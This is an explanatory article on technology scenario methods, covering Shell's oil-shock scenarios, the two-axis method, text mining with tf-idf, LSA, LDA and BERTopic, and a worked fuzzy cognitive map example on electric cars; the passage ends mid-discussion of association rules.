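# Scenario methods for anticipating technology: text mining, computer-aided design, hidden valuations and evidence of usefulness

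## What a technology scenario is and how one is made

A technology scenario is a written account of how a technology and the world around it could develop, starting from present conditions and ending in one possible future. Analysts nearly always write several together, so that an organisation can consider how its decisions would fare in each. The practice grew out of American military planning in the 1950s and entered corporate strategy around 1970. It has lately spread to computer science. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) counted the papers on emerging technologies that used scenario methods, and found an average of two a year between 2015 and 2020 and 15 in 2024.

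Definitions of a scenario usually start from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. As *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) restates the book's definition, a scenario is an imagined chain of events that analysts write to show what causes what and where somebody could still decide differently. Dozens of rival definitions followed, and people in the field often complained about the confusion. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) tested this complaint by collecting 77 published definitions and counting their words. They found broad agreement that a scenario concerns the future, describes outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set whose members differ meaningfully. Their texts came mostly from a single tradition of scenario work, so some agreement was to be expected.

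A scenario about delivery drones might describe how a crash in 2029 leads the regulator to demand one pilot per aircraft, pilots' wages cancel out the savings, and by 2036 drones carry little besides blood samples. By contrast, "Drones will carry 12% of the city's parcels in 2036" is a point forecast, "There is a 30% chance that regulators will let one operator supervise a whole fleet" is a probability, and a parcel company's schedule for buying aircraft is a plan.

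People often blur these distinctions. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, complained that most so-called scenarios merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. In *Scenarios* (1985), he called these "first-generation" scenarios and considered them useless to decision makers. The distinction between a scenario and a plan is clearer, at least in theory. In the basic version of the method, according to Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, the organisation that commissions the scenarios does not appear in them as an actor. The scenarios describe its surroundings, and it considers its own choices afterwards. Kahn found this separation convenient. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), he remarked that someone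 who describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy.

Scenarios also differ in the question they answer. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort them into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?). A predictive study of drones would extend present trends in parcel traffic and vary the assumptions a little. An explorative study, the kind that made the method famous, would examine how different rules or better batteries might change the trade. A normative study might start with a city's goal of having no diesel vans by 2036 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have called the predictive kind "scenarios", but they keep the term because so many practitioners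 use it.

### Shell and the oil shock

Kahn developed his scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. He put no probabilities on them. In the 1960s he founded the Hudson Institute, and two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Wack of Shell, asked him whether the technique would work for business. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, both men changed the meaning of "scenario" from a chain of events leading out of the present to one of several alternative states of the future. Most current definitions allow for both the end state and the path to it.

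Since 1965 Shell had planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which forecast six years ahead and assumed, in Wack's words, "more of the same". But longer-range studies inside the company suggested that the oil market would soon turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. In 1971 Wack's group wrote four scenarios. One was free of surprises. In another, the governments of producing countries tripled their tax take and growth slowed. In a third, economic growth fell by half, and in the fourth, demand shifted from oil to coal and nuclear power. Top management found the scenarios reasonable but did not know how to use them.

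The scenarios of September 1972 were more forceful. The A family assumed that oil supply would be disrupted in 1975, when the Tehran agreement on oil taxes was due for renegotiation. Its scenarios differed in whether private enterprise coped, governments stepped in, or nobody solved the problem and an energy crisis followed. The B family assumed that enough oil would turn up, and Wack's group wrote it largely to discredit that assumption. They called one of the B scenarios the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves required, but the scenario needed all of them to succeed. If there were only three provinces and their odds were independent, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. The second miracle was that producing countries would pump at full capacity for their customers'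 benefit and leave the proceeds in the bank for inflation to erode. The third was a world with no wars or accidents, because no spare capacity would remain to cover them. In 1973 the group dropped the B family and described Shell as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend.

The embargo began that October, and oil prices quadrupled. Shell (2013), in a book marking forty years of its scenarios, says its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Writers on the method, including Abdelwahed and colleagues, have repeated versions of this claim ever since.

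Shell's early scenarios had a mixed record. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and later reviewed the scenario books. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. His own guess, which he had given to a Shell chairman before he worked there, was $10 to $12, and he recalls that the actual rise matched it. The 1972 scenarios also got the date of the rise wrong by about two years. Wack conceded that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after that presentation. Jefferson also traces an expensive mistake, rarely mentioned in accounts of the scenarios, to the 1971 books. They encouraged Shell to expect a large future for nuclear power, and in 1973 it bought half of Gulf General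 Atomics, a reactor business. Shell left in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Shell was not the only oil company to foresee trouble. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a 1967 BP study that predicted that the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) would constrain supply, and Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that other oil companies warned governments of shortages. Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they altered the company's operating strategy and regards the legend as largely a product of business schools and self-promotion. Turnbull, who worked through Wack's papers, welcomes the challenge to the legend but finds that the forecasts did influence the company.

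Even if Turnbull is right, the case is one firm and one shock, with no comparable firm that went without scenarios, and people retell it because it came out well. Wright and colleagues argue more generally that anecdotes of success are insufficient evidence that a method works. In defence of Shell-style scenario planning, Harvard Business Review (2013) argued that it "has never really been about predicting the future". That is a fair description of the aim, but if prediction is not the test, the near-hit of 1973 cannot count in the method's favour. Experiments would instead need to show that people who use scenarios judge and decide better than they otherwise would.

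### From a question to a set of stories

Wright and colleagues report that published versions of the exercise have anywhere from five steps to fifteen or more, though the core varies little. For example, a parcel company might use the exercise to help decide whether to build three rooftop depots for delivery drones.

The team first fixes a question and a horizon. The decision is whether to build the depot, so the scenario question has to be about the surroundings: what could parcel delivery in this city look like in 2036? Ten years makes sense if a depot needs about that long to pay for itself. Shell reasoned similarly when it tested the effects of a delayed oil shock. It tried a delay of five years, a typical time for bringing a new oil facility into service, and one of fifteen years, a typical time for writing off its cost.

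Next the team collects drivers, the factors that will shape that future. Many teams use the PESTEL checklist (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal). The drivers come from workshops and interviews, and increasingly from text mining, the automatic extraction of topics and terms from large bodies of text. Better-run exercises also bring in outsiders with unconventional views, because colleagues tend to think of the same things. For the drones, suppose the team identifies six: flight rules, battery performance, residents' tolerance of noise, couriers' wages, the volume of online shopping, and the number of van drivers about to retire.

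Not all of these are uncertain. Wack insisted on separating "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, anyone can say that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. The retirements are also predetermined, because the company already employs the drivers and knows their ages. Every scenario therefore includes the same retirements. The team then ranks the other five by how much they matter to the depots and how little anyone knows about them. Flight rules and batteries rank highest.

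The next step is to list each driver's projections, the alternative states it might take. For flight rules, "loose" could mean that one operator may supervise twenty aircraft and "strict" that each aircraft needs its own pilot. Five uncertain drivers with two projections each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and with three projections each they give 3⁵ = 243, which is too many to write or read as separate stories.

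Practitioners cut the number down in three broad ways. The intuitive school relies on a group's discussion of what would plausibly cause what. The cross-impact school has experts score how strongly each driver influences the others, then looks for combinations consistent with those influences. The consistency-based school rates pairs of projections for compatibility and rejects any combination that contains a contradiction. Histories of the field group the methods by tradition instead. Wright and colleagues list Intuitive Logics, the French school La Prospective and Probabilistic Modified Trends, and say that the last two concentrate on the most probable futures and depend on experts in quantitative modelling. The cross-impact and consistency-based methods require calculation, while the intuitive method has a well-known shortcut.

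### Two axes, four scenarios

The shortcut is to take the two drivers that are most important and most uncertain, draw them as crossing axes, and write one scenario for each corner. For the parcel company:

| | Batteries improve greatly | Batteries stall |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose flight rules** | *Open sky*: drones carry most light parcels, and rivals rush in | *Short hops*: drones work only within a few kilometres of a depot, so many small depots beat three large ones |
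| **Strict flight rules** | *Grounded*: capable aircraft serve hospitals only, while the same batteries make electric vans cheaper | *Vans as before*: drones remain a novelty |

The two axes should be largely independent of each other. Cost per delivery, for example, depends heavily on flight rules, since requiring one pilot per aircraft means a full wage for every flight. If cost and rules were the two axes, the corner with strict rules and very cheap deliveries would be close to impossible. The writer also has to give each remaining driver a projection that suits the corner. Noise complaints, for instance, probably run high in the scenario where regulators impose strict rules.

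Peter Schwartz, another Shell veteran, popularised the two-axis method in the appendix to his 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) credits the method with much of the later spread of scenario work, because consultants can demonstrate it quickly and clients remember the results. Wack, the best-known practitioner of scenario planning, had tried the same layout around 1970 for Shell's French company, crossing the supply of natural gas with the future of France's oil regulations. He found that combining obvious uncertainties gave only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The exercise was useful to him because it prompted study of how the uncertainties interacted. He regarded the layout, now the form of the method that most people learn, as a first draft.

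Each corner of the grid still needs a story. For *Grounded*, someone has to explain how the city gets there from 2026, including who objects, what the regulator does about it, and when the investors lose patience. *The Current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) surveyed the available techniques and observed that most include very little guidance on creating the stories and focus on the underlying logic.

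### Judging the stories and using them

Five criteria for scenarios recur in the literature, and Abdelwahed and colleagues define each of them. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It is internally consistent if the logics it combines do not contradict one another; *Grounded*, for example, cannot also include widespread grocery delivery by drone. It is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, and challenging if it upsets the organisation's conventional expectations. The fifth criterion applies to the whole set, whose members should differ in structure. Three scenarios in which drones carry 10%, 15% and 20% of parcels do not meet it, because they differ only in one quantity.

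Plausibility is the hardest of these to define. Wright and colleagues call it socially negotiated, meaning that it depends on who takes part in the discussion. Logistics managers may dismiss a near-total ban on drones, even though people living under the flight path would find one easy to imagine.

The criteria also conflict with each other. Wack found that surprise-free scenarios rarely come true, but he always included one because managers tend to reject a whole set if none of it matches their own outlook. The three-miracles scenario deliberately broke the plausibility rule, and by Wack's account the B family was the main reason top management paid attention in 1972. The 1971 set met most of the criteria and covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but it led to no action.

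The last step is to test the decision against each story. Three large depots earn a lot in *Open sky*, but they are too few and too far apart in *Short hops* and a burden in the other two. Leasing a single site with a break clause earns less in the best case and loses little in the rest. Wright and colleagues describe the aim as a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably whatever happens, and they mention get-out clauses in contracts as one way to achieve it. Shell used its delayed-shock scenarios for a related purpose, to measure the "regret" of preparing for a disruption that failed to arrive on time.

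However, the comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If *Open sky* were 90% likely, the cautious lease could be a poor choice, and if it were 10% likely, the three depots would be reckless. Because the team treats its four stories as equally plausible, the company can't tell from them which case it is in. It must either get probabilities from somewhere else or accept that it is paying for insurance without knowing whether the price is fair.

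## Finding drivers by mining the web and other texts

The parcel company's team listed its drivers before it wrote any stories. If nobody had thought of noise, no scenario would have included it, however carefully the team drew its grid. Compiling the list by hand takes experts and a lot of reading. *Towards an Automatic Construction of Simulation Scenarios* (Davis, Jetter and Giabbanelli, 2023) calls this work the main bottleneck in scenario planning.

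Text mining uses software to do some of the reading, and is called web mining when the texts come from the web. In *Extending the knowledge base of foresight*, Kayser and Blind (2017) argued that foresight, the wider practice of exploring possible futures to inform decisions, rarely used the growing stock of digital text. They thought sources such as Twitter would bring in more people and more views, and would draw attention to social change. Mining does seem to save reading, but it is more doubtful that it broadens the range of views, because the people who write most about a technology are often not the people it will affect.

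### From web pages to weighted words

Suppose the parcel company wants to check its six drivers against what people write about delivery drones. It first has to choose its sources, and that choice determines much of the result and ranks some people's concerns above others'. Patents would yield rotors and batteries, trade websites would yield funding rounds, and local newspapers would yield residents' complaints.

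A program called a scraper then visits the chosen pages, copies the text and stores it in a database. The copied text usually includes menus, adverts and cookie notices. Unless the team removes these, the software may well identify "accept", "cookies" and "privacy" as a leading theme in drone delivery.

Davis and colleagues describe the usual steps for cleaning the text further so that its words can be counted. The program drops words that carry little information, such as "a" and "the" (stop words), reduces "flies" and "flying" to "fly" (lemmatisation), and merges synonyms using a general or specialised dictionary. Dropping stop words can remove information that matters for studying the future, since widely used lists include "will" and "not". After cleaning, "regulators will not allow it" and "regulators allow it" can look the same.

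Simple counts are little help at this point, because the commonest word in a thousand articles about drones is likely to be "drone". A standard remedy is a weight called tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times that term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. Take one article from a collection of 1,000, with logarithms to base 10:

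| Term | Times in this article | Articles containing it | log(N / df) | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| battery | 5 | 500 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| noise | 6 | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| curfew | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

"Curfew" ranks highest, although it occurs only four times, because hardly any other article contains it. A reader could guess from the last two rows that the article is about restricting night flights. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula, for instance to correct for document length.

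The score measures how well a term distinguishes one document from the rest, which is a poor guide to how important the term is. Batteries were one of the parcel company's two most important drivers, but "battery" scores low because half the articles mention it. A rare misspelling or the surname of a start-up's founder could easily score higher.

### Topics and maps

Key terms for single articles don't describe the subject as a whole, so the next step is to find groups of words that tend to appear together, on the assumption that each group reflects a theme. Scenario researchers have mostly used two statistical methods to find these groups.

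Latent semantic analysis (LSA) starts from a table with a row for each term and a column for each document, filled with counts or tf-idf weights. Singular value decomposition factors this table, X, into three others. The analyst keeps only the k strongest patterns, so that X ≈ UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, where Uₖ describes the terms, Vₖ describes the documents and Σₖ holds the strength of each pattern. A word first described by a thousand numbers, one for each article, might then be described by a hundred. This compression gives more similar numbers to words that appear alongside similar words. "Noise" and "racket" may never share an article, but if both appear alongside "residents" and "night", LSA treats them as related.

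Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) rests on a simplified account of how people write. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. To produce a word, the imaginary writer draws a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. The probability of word w in document d is therefore

P(w | d) = Σₖ P(w | topic k) × P(topic k | d)

Suppose "noise" makes up 4% of the words in a topic about neighbours and 0.5% of the words in a topic about regulation. In an article that is 70% neighbours and 30% regulation, its expected share is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or just under 3%. Nobody gives the software the topics or the mixtures. It starts from the words alone and searches for the topics and mixtures that would best account for them. (The Dirichlet distribution, which supplies the name, expresses the starting assumption about the mixtures, typically that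 each document is mostly about a few things.)

A newer method, BERTopic, uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the texts into clusters. It describes each cluster by the words that are common in it and rare in the others, which it finds with a variant of tf-idf. *Mapping Technological Futures* (Skórski, Landowska and Rajda, 2025) applied it to 1.5 million posts about technology on X (formerly Twitter).

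With LSA and LDA, the analyst has to choose the number of topics. BERTopic by default works out the number of clusters itself, guided by settings such as the minimum cluster size. The choice of method and settings can change the results considerably. For *What Twitter Data Tell Us about the Future?* (2023), Skórski and colleagues analysed more than a million tweets by futurists and obtained 15 topics with LDA and 100 with BERTopic. The version of BERTopic they used needs the number in advance, so they tried numbers from 25 to 150, scored how well the words in each topic belonged together, and read samples before settling on 100. They also had to name the topics, since the software returns only lists of words.

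Many teams then map terms or topics as points and draw lines between those that often occur together. On the parcel company's map, a line might join "noise" to "curfew", but it would not show whether noise leads to curfews or curfews prompt people to write about noise. Some researchers go on to build a fuzzy cognitive map, which replaces such lines with weighted causal arrows.

People still have to turn the map into drivers. "Noise, night, resident, complaint, council" points fairly clearly to residents' tolerance of noise, which could rise or fall and would affect the depots either way. "Webinar, register, join, free" is also a topic, but it doesn't suggest a driver. *Technology Trend Research & Forecasting* (Boot, 2022), a master's thesis at Leiden University, shows how this step can be done. Boot ranked the terms in a set of published trend reports by tf-idf and by how many other terms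 occurred near them, and took the resulting trends to a workshop with experts from the consultancy BearingPoint. Much as they would have without a computer, the participants then named the driving forces, ranked them by impact and uncertainty, and picked two axes.

### The quantified self

Victoria Kayser and Erduana Shala, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, did the best-known work on mining for scenarios. They began with scientific publications and reports. In their 2014 conference paper, *Generating Futures from Text*, they built two versions of a text-mining procedure, one on commercial software and one of their own, and tested them in two case studies. The methods included topic modelling and concept mapping, according to a later book chapter of the same name. The output helped to define the field the scenarios would cover and gave participants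 material for discussing influences. This is useful but covers only the opening phase of a scenario exercise, and it draws only on what researchers and report writers chose to publish.

*Scenario development using web mining for outlining technology futures* (Kayser and Shala, 2020) proposes a new scenario process built around web data. Its example is the "quantified self", the habit of tracking one's own steps, sleep or heart rate with apps and wearable devices. The topic suits web data because users discuss it online at least as readily as scientists write papers about it.

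According to Davis and colleagues, Kayser and Shala scraped web material that tweets referred to, so Twitter served partly as a way to find other texts. A tweet is usually too short to explain much, but it can link to a full article that the person sharing it has already judged worth reading. *Twitter data analysis as contribution to strategic foresight* describes an earlier foresight exercise on European health policy that also began with the links in tweets. The analysts then mapped the network of users to find the central actors in the debate and used hashtags to look for drivers.

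Kayser and Shala fed their text into Leximancer, a commercial program that draws a concept map and puts bubbles around groups of concepts that appear to form a theme. They supplemented the map with LDA topics. People then used the visualisations as a starting point for discussing what the scenarios should contain, found projections for each influence, and put the scenarios together by hand.

Davis and colleagues report that this last stage included "morphological analysis" to explore all the options. They explain the term as trimming words to their roots, which is its meaning in linguistics. In foresight it normally means listing each driver's possible states in a table and combining them, which better fits the stated purpose.

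Kayser and Shala concluded that the quick overview "remarkably reduces the reading effort". This is plausible, since a map of concepts takes minutes to scan and the pages behind it would take days to read. But they designed the process themselves, and their judgement concerns only one topic, the quantified self. A proper test would compare the hours they spent and the drivers they found with those of a second team that studied the same topic by reading alone, since a team that reads less may miss more drivers.

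They also found that analysts still had to search for future projections manually, although the automatic results guided the search. This is probably because LSA and LDA ignore word order and record only which words occur together. The methods might show that "insurance" occurs with "heart rate" and "data". A projection, however, is a whole claim, such as that insurers will demand data from trackers or that the law will forbid it, and different authors are likely to word it differently. Mining therefore saved effort in gathering material, but the team still had to work out what might happen.

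### Eleven studies and their sources

Few other researchers had tried anything similar. Davis and colleagues searched six databases for work published between 1995 and February 2022 that mentioned "scenario development" together with text mining, data mining, web mining or natural language processing. They examined 420 abstracts, 262 of them from Google Scholar. After removing duplicates and papers that did not connect text mining with scenarios, they had 161. They cut these to 41 after a closer look, and to 11 after reading the papers in full. Some of the rejected papers discussed the potential of text mining without building a scenario.

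All 11 studies appeared between 2016 and 2021. The search could have missed papers that used only the phrase "scenario planning". Davis and colleagues argue that authors tend to use both phrases, but it is safer to treat 11 as a minimum.

Four of the studies used news feeds, two of them alongside patents, research papers and reports. Another four scraped general technology websites. Only Kayser and Shala used Twitter. Of the remaining two, one mined EU documents and scientific journals, and the other asked users to type in the material. The four website studies all came from Seoul National University, and each took a few thousand articles from five sites. The only site all four used was *MIT Technology Review*. One of the four studies, by Kwon, Kim and Park, used LSA to explore the social impacts of drones, and the parcel company could have started from it.

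The news studies were the hardest to check because none of the four teams fully disclosed its sources or the volume of text. One team reported "about" 15 million articles and another approximately 48,000, while the other two gave no figure. Only one team listed its sources, and the list was incomplete. Others gave descriptions such as "29 domestic press agencies". If a driver such as noise is missing from the results, a reader therefore can't tell whether journalists ignored it or the feed left out the local papers.

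The methods were more uniform. Ten of the 11 studies used some form of topic modelling. Five of these used LSA, one used LDA, and one used word2vec, which represents each word by numbers learned from its neighbours. The other three did not specify a technique. The eleventh study used BERT, a language model that can extract statements from text by answering questions about it. Six studies linked their findings in some kind of graph, but only one produced a quantitative model that generated scenarios. In the rest, people built the models and interpreted the findings.

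Davis and colleagues concluded that people still had to write the stories in scenarios, though they allowed that tools such as ChatGPT might change this. Researchers have since begun to draft scenarios with large language models, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, but better drafting does not make up for poorly chosen sources.

### Access to Twitter since 2023

Repeating the quantified-self study would now be harder and probably more expensive. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, which programs use to request posts in bulk. A scientist writing in Fortune (2023) said their laboratory had used the API to collect more than 80 million observations over a decade, for research on topics such as e-cigarettes and misinformation about COVID-19. Other platforms also restricted access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*,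 describes a "post-API" environment and notes that Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

X has since changed its prices again. Its two flat-rate plans cost $200 and $5,000 (Duong 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*), but it now offers pay-per-use access and an enterprise plan. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reported that the free plan effectively ended in February 2026, except for apps that serve the public good, and that X moved its other active users to the paid system with a one-time $10 voucher. A small study may cost less under this system than under the flat rates, but one that needs a million posts probably would not. heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* points out that Threads, Mastodon and Bluesky provide free interfaces, though Threads limits what developers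 can do with its interface and the other two have far fewer users.

European law may restore access for some researchers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026) and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that the law focuses on "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to elections. A university team studying delivery drones might struggle to show that its research concerns such risks, and a parcel company would find it even harder.

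Only one of the 11 studies in the review used Twitter, so losing it as a source has affected scenario researchers less than public-health researchers. The loss is a bigger setback for Kayser and Blind's hope of bringing in new voices, because Twitter was their leading example of a source that could do this.

### What mined texts leave out

Even when Twitter data was free, a million posts could come from very few people. Skórski and colleagues collected posts from about 400 technology influencers, whom a panel of experts had chosen partly for posting consistently about technology. Ten of these accounts wrote 13% of the posts. On one robotics topic, a single account wrote about 7,500 posts, 70% of the total, while the next most active account wrote 951. The collection held 1.46 million posts but only 1.2 million different texts, so more than one post in six repeated the wording of another.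 Skórski and colleagues used mainly English posts because the software works better on English, and they acknowledge the resulting bias.

Such data leave out people who do not post. A van driver close to retirement, for example, has little reason to tweet about the future of logistics. Van drivers' retirements were one of the parcel company's six drivers of change, but the evidence for them was in its personnel files, where a web scraper would not find it. Interviews and workshops also miss people, but an organiser can at least notice who is missing and invite them.

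Mining also works badly for things that do not yet have a name. Before people agree on a word for a new problem, their complaints about it are scattered and use different vocabularies, and a topic model will probably distribute them among the topics it already has. Sonk and Tunger (2025), in *Trend Mining with Orange*, modelled the topics of scientific publications on urban mobility and accept that the method estimates future development from past development. They point out that most quantifiable methods do the same, and want futures researchers to use topic modelling more. That defence is fair for monitoring trends but weaker for scenarios, which Wack's group at Shell used to prepare managers for a break with the trend.

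The size of a topic is not a reliable measure of its importance. In the data of Skórski and colleagues, posts on climate change peaked during the World Economic Forum in January 2022 and again during the UN climate conference that November because the conferences gave influencers something to post about, not because the climate mattered more in those weeks. After Skórski and colleagues set aside subjects unrelated to technology, the largest topic, with 27,231 posts, was labelled "Disruptv, Vimeo, and Episode Video". A team that ranked drivers by topic size would put this topic, which looks like publicity for a video series, ahead of both climate change and machine learning.

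Skórski and colleagues also measured the tone of the posts and found more hope than anxiety, with median scores of 0.63 and 0.58 across topics. They calculated hope as anticipation plus trust, and anxiety as anticipation plus fear. Because anticipation counts towards both, the comparison depends on whether the posts expressed more trust or more fear. This may reflect the mood of technology influencers, but it is not evidence that the technologies will turn out well.

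Most text about a technology describes the present, even when it uses the word "future". Researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and the Fraunhofer institute tried to separate statements about the future from those about the present in *An Exploration of the Potential of Machine Learning Tools for Media Analysis*. They searched 447,486 English-language news articles from 2019 and 2020 for keywords such as "scenario", "outlook", "impact" and "future", which produced 96,111 passages. A keyword search like this misses many forecasts, such as "Every drone will need its own pilot until 2030", which contains none of the words on their list.

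The researchers then labelled about 560 passages by hand. They counted predictions, warnings, expectations and open questions as forward-looking, and excluded announcements of concrete plans, very short-term forecasts and reports of effects that had already occurred. They trained a neural network on these examples, corrected its early results and trained it again. It was 98% accurate on the passages it was trained on, but only about 75% accurate on new ones.

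Some of the network's errors were basic. It scored a report that the German politician Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer had announced she would not run for chancellor at 0.94, although that decision had already been made. It gave only 0.68 to a prediction that long school closures could set back struggling pupils, which is the kind of statement a scenario team would want.

Identifying the forecasters was no easier. The researchers suspected that the pandemic had brought more experts into the news with statements about the future, and the number of named people with at least one publication rose by 45% between 2019 and 2020. But the software could not distinguish the person making a forecast from someone merely mentioned in the passage. Many of the "published" people were politicians, and the publication database listed Abraham Lincoln as an author. The researchers recommend such tools only for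 a first sorting of large collections, with people checking the results. Because roughly one label in four was wrong, a scenario team that skipped the checking would rely on thousands of mislabeled sentences.

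## Turning text into a causal model

Even with a complete list of the drivers of change, the parcel company would not know what happens when one of them changes. If the regulator loosens the flight rules, more drones fly, residents hear more noise, and their complaints may persuade the regulator to tighten the rules again. To write that scenario, someone has to decide which factors affect which others, in what direction and how strongly, because a topic model does not provide this information.

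The work grows quickly with the number of factors. The company's six drivers make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, because the effect of noise on flight rules is considered separately from the effect of flight rules on noise. A group of experts can discuss 30 pairs in a morning. With 52 factors there are 2,652 pairs, which makes automation more attractive.

### Three kinds of map

In their 2023 review, Davis and colleagues found three kinds of map in the studies that linked mined terms together. They differ in how much each link tells the reader:

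| Kind of map | The link between noise and curfews | What a team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Association map | A plain line | See which subjects go together |
| Causal diagram | An arrow from noise to curfews, often marked plus or minus | Trace which factors a change could reach |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | The same arrow with a weight, such as 0.8 | Run the map and compare the effects |

The concept map in Kayser and Shala's quantified-self study was of the first kind. Park and colleagues drew a causal diagram in 2016 for a disaster scenario about an extreme cold wave. Two of the 11 studies in the review built fuzzy cognitive maps, in which each link from one factor to another has a weight between -1 and 1. A negative weight means the second factor falls when the first rises.

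Even the third kind leaves out a lot. Davis and colleagues point out that real influences can be delayed, seasonal or dependent on other conditions. For example, residents might put up with drones for a year and then all complain in the same week, which a single weight can't represent.

Fuzzy cognitive maps have been drawn from texts since the engineer Bart Kosko invented them in the 1980s. According to *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), he based the first published one on his own reading of a 1982 newspaper opinion piece by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*, Jetter and Kok (2014) argued that the maps suit work on the future because they can combine many sources and force people to make their assumptions explicit. They also complained that the field was slow to adopt the maps.

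### Running a fuzzy cognitive map

The main studies of this method concern electric cars, so this example does too. It has three factors: charging points, electric-car sales and battery cost. In this example, which uses invented weights, more charging points raise sales (0.6), higher sales reduce battery cost through mass production (-0.5), and a higher battery cost reduces sales (-0.7).

At each step the computer updates every factor by the same rule:

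x_j(t+1) = f( Σᵢ w_ij × x_i(t) )

Here x_i(t) is the value of factor i at step t, and w_ij is the weight of the arrow from factor i to factor j. For each factor j, the computer multiplies the value of every factor that points to j by the weight of its arrow, then adds up the results. The function f then squeezes the sum into a fixed range. This example uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which keeps values between -1 and 1. Other versions keep them between 0 and 1, or add the factor's own previous value to the sum.

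Holding charging points at 1 simulates a programme of building them. The other two factors, sales and battery cost, start at 0, meaning no change. At the first step, sales become tanh(0.6 × 1 - 0.7 × 0) = 0.54, while battery cost stays at 0 because sales started at 0. At the second step, battery cost becomes tanh(-0.5 × 0.54) = -0.26. At the third, the lower cost raises sales to tanh(0.6 + 0.7 × 0.26) = 0.65.

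| Step | Charging points | Sales | Battery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | -0.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.65 | -0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.65 | -0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | -0.32 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.68 | -0.33 |

After that the values barely change, and the map settles with sales near 0.68 and battery cost near -0.33. Without the arrow from battery cost back to sales, which closes the feedback loop, sales would have stopped at 0.54. People easily miss this sort of effect when they read a diagram by eye.

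These values are changes on an arbitrary scale, not forecasts. A value of 0.68 does not mean that sales rise by 68%, and the steps are not months or years. A team can conclude little more than that, on these assumptions, sales go up, battery cost goes down, and the feedback between them matters.

In some maps, the values never settle. Panda and colleagues distinguish a fixed point, where the values stop changing, from a limit cycle, where the same series of values repeats forever. The values can also change chaotically, without ever repeating.

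### Weights from futurist websites

The weights usually come from experts or historical data. In *On the development of Fuzzy Cognitive Map (FCM)-based scenario using futuristic data*, Kim and Park (2015) objected that experts' maps can be biased and tend to cover only fairly simple systems, while a map fitted to historical data assumes that past trends will continue. They proposed using websites and online communities where experts and the public discuss the future. Jieun Kim's doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Utilization of Online Community Information for Technology Planning* (2016), called this material "futuristic data".

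Kim, Han, Lee and Park applied the idea to electric vehicles in a 2016 article, *Futuristic data-driven scenario building*. They scraped five websites, found terms with latent semantic analysis, and linked them with association rules. An association rule is an if-then statement about things that occur together, such as a retailer's finding that customers who buy bread often buy butter.

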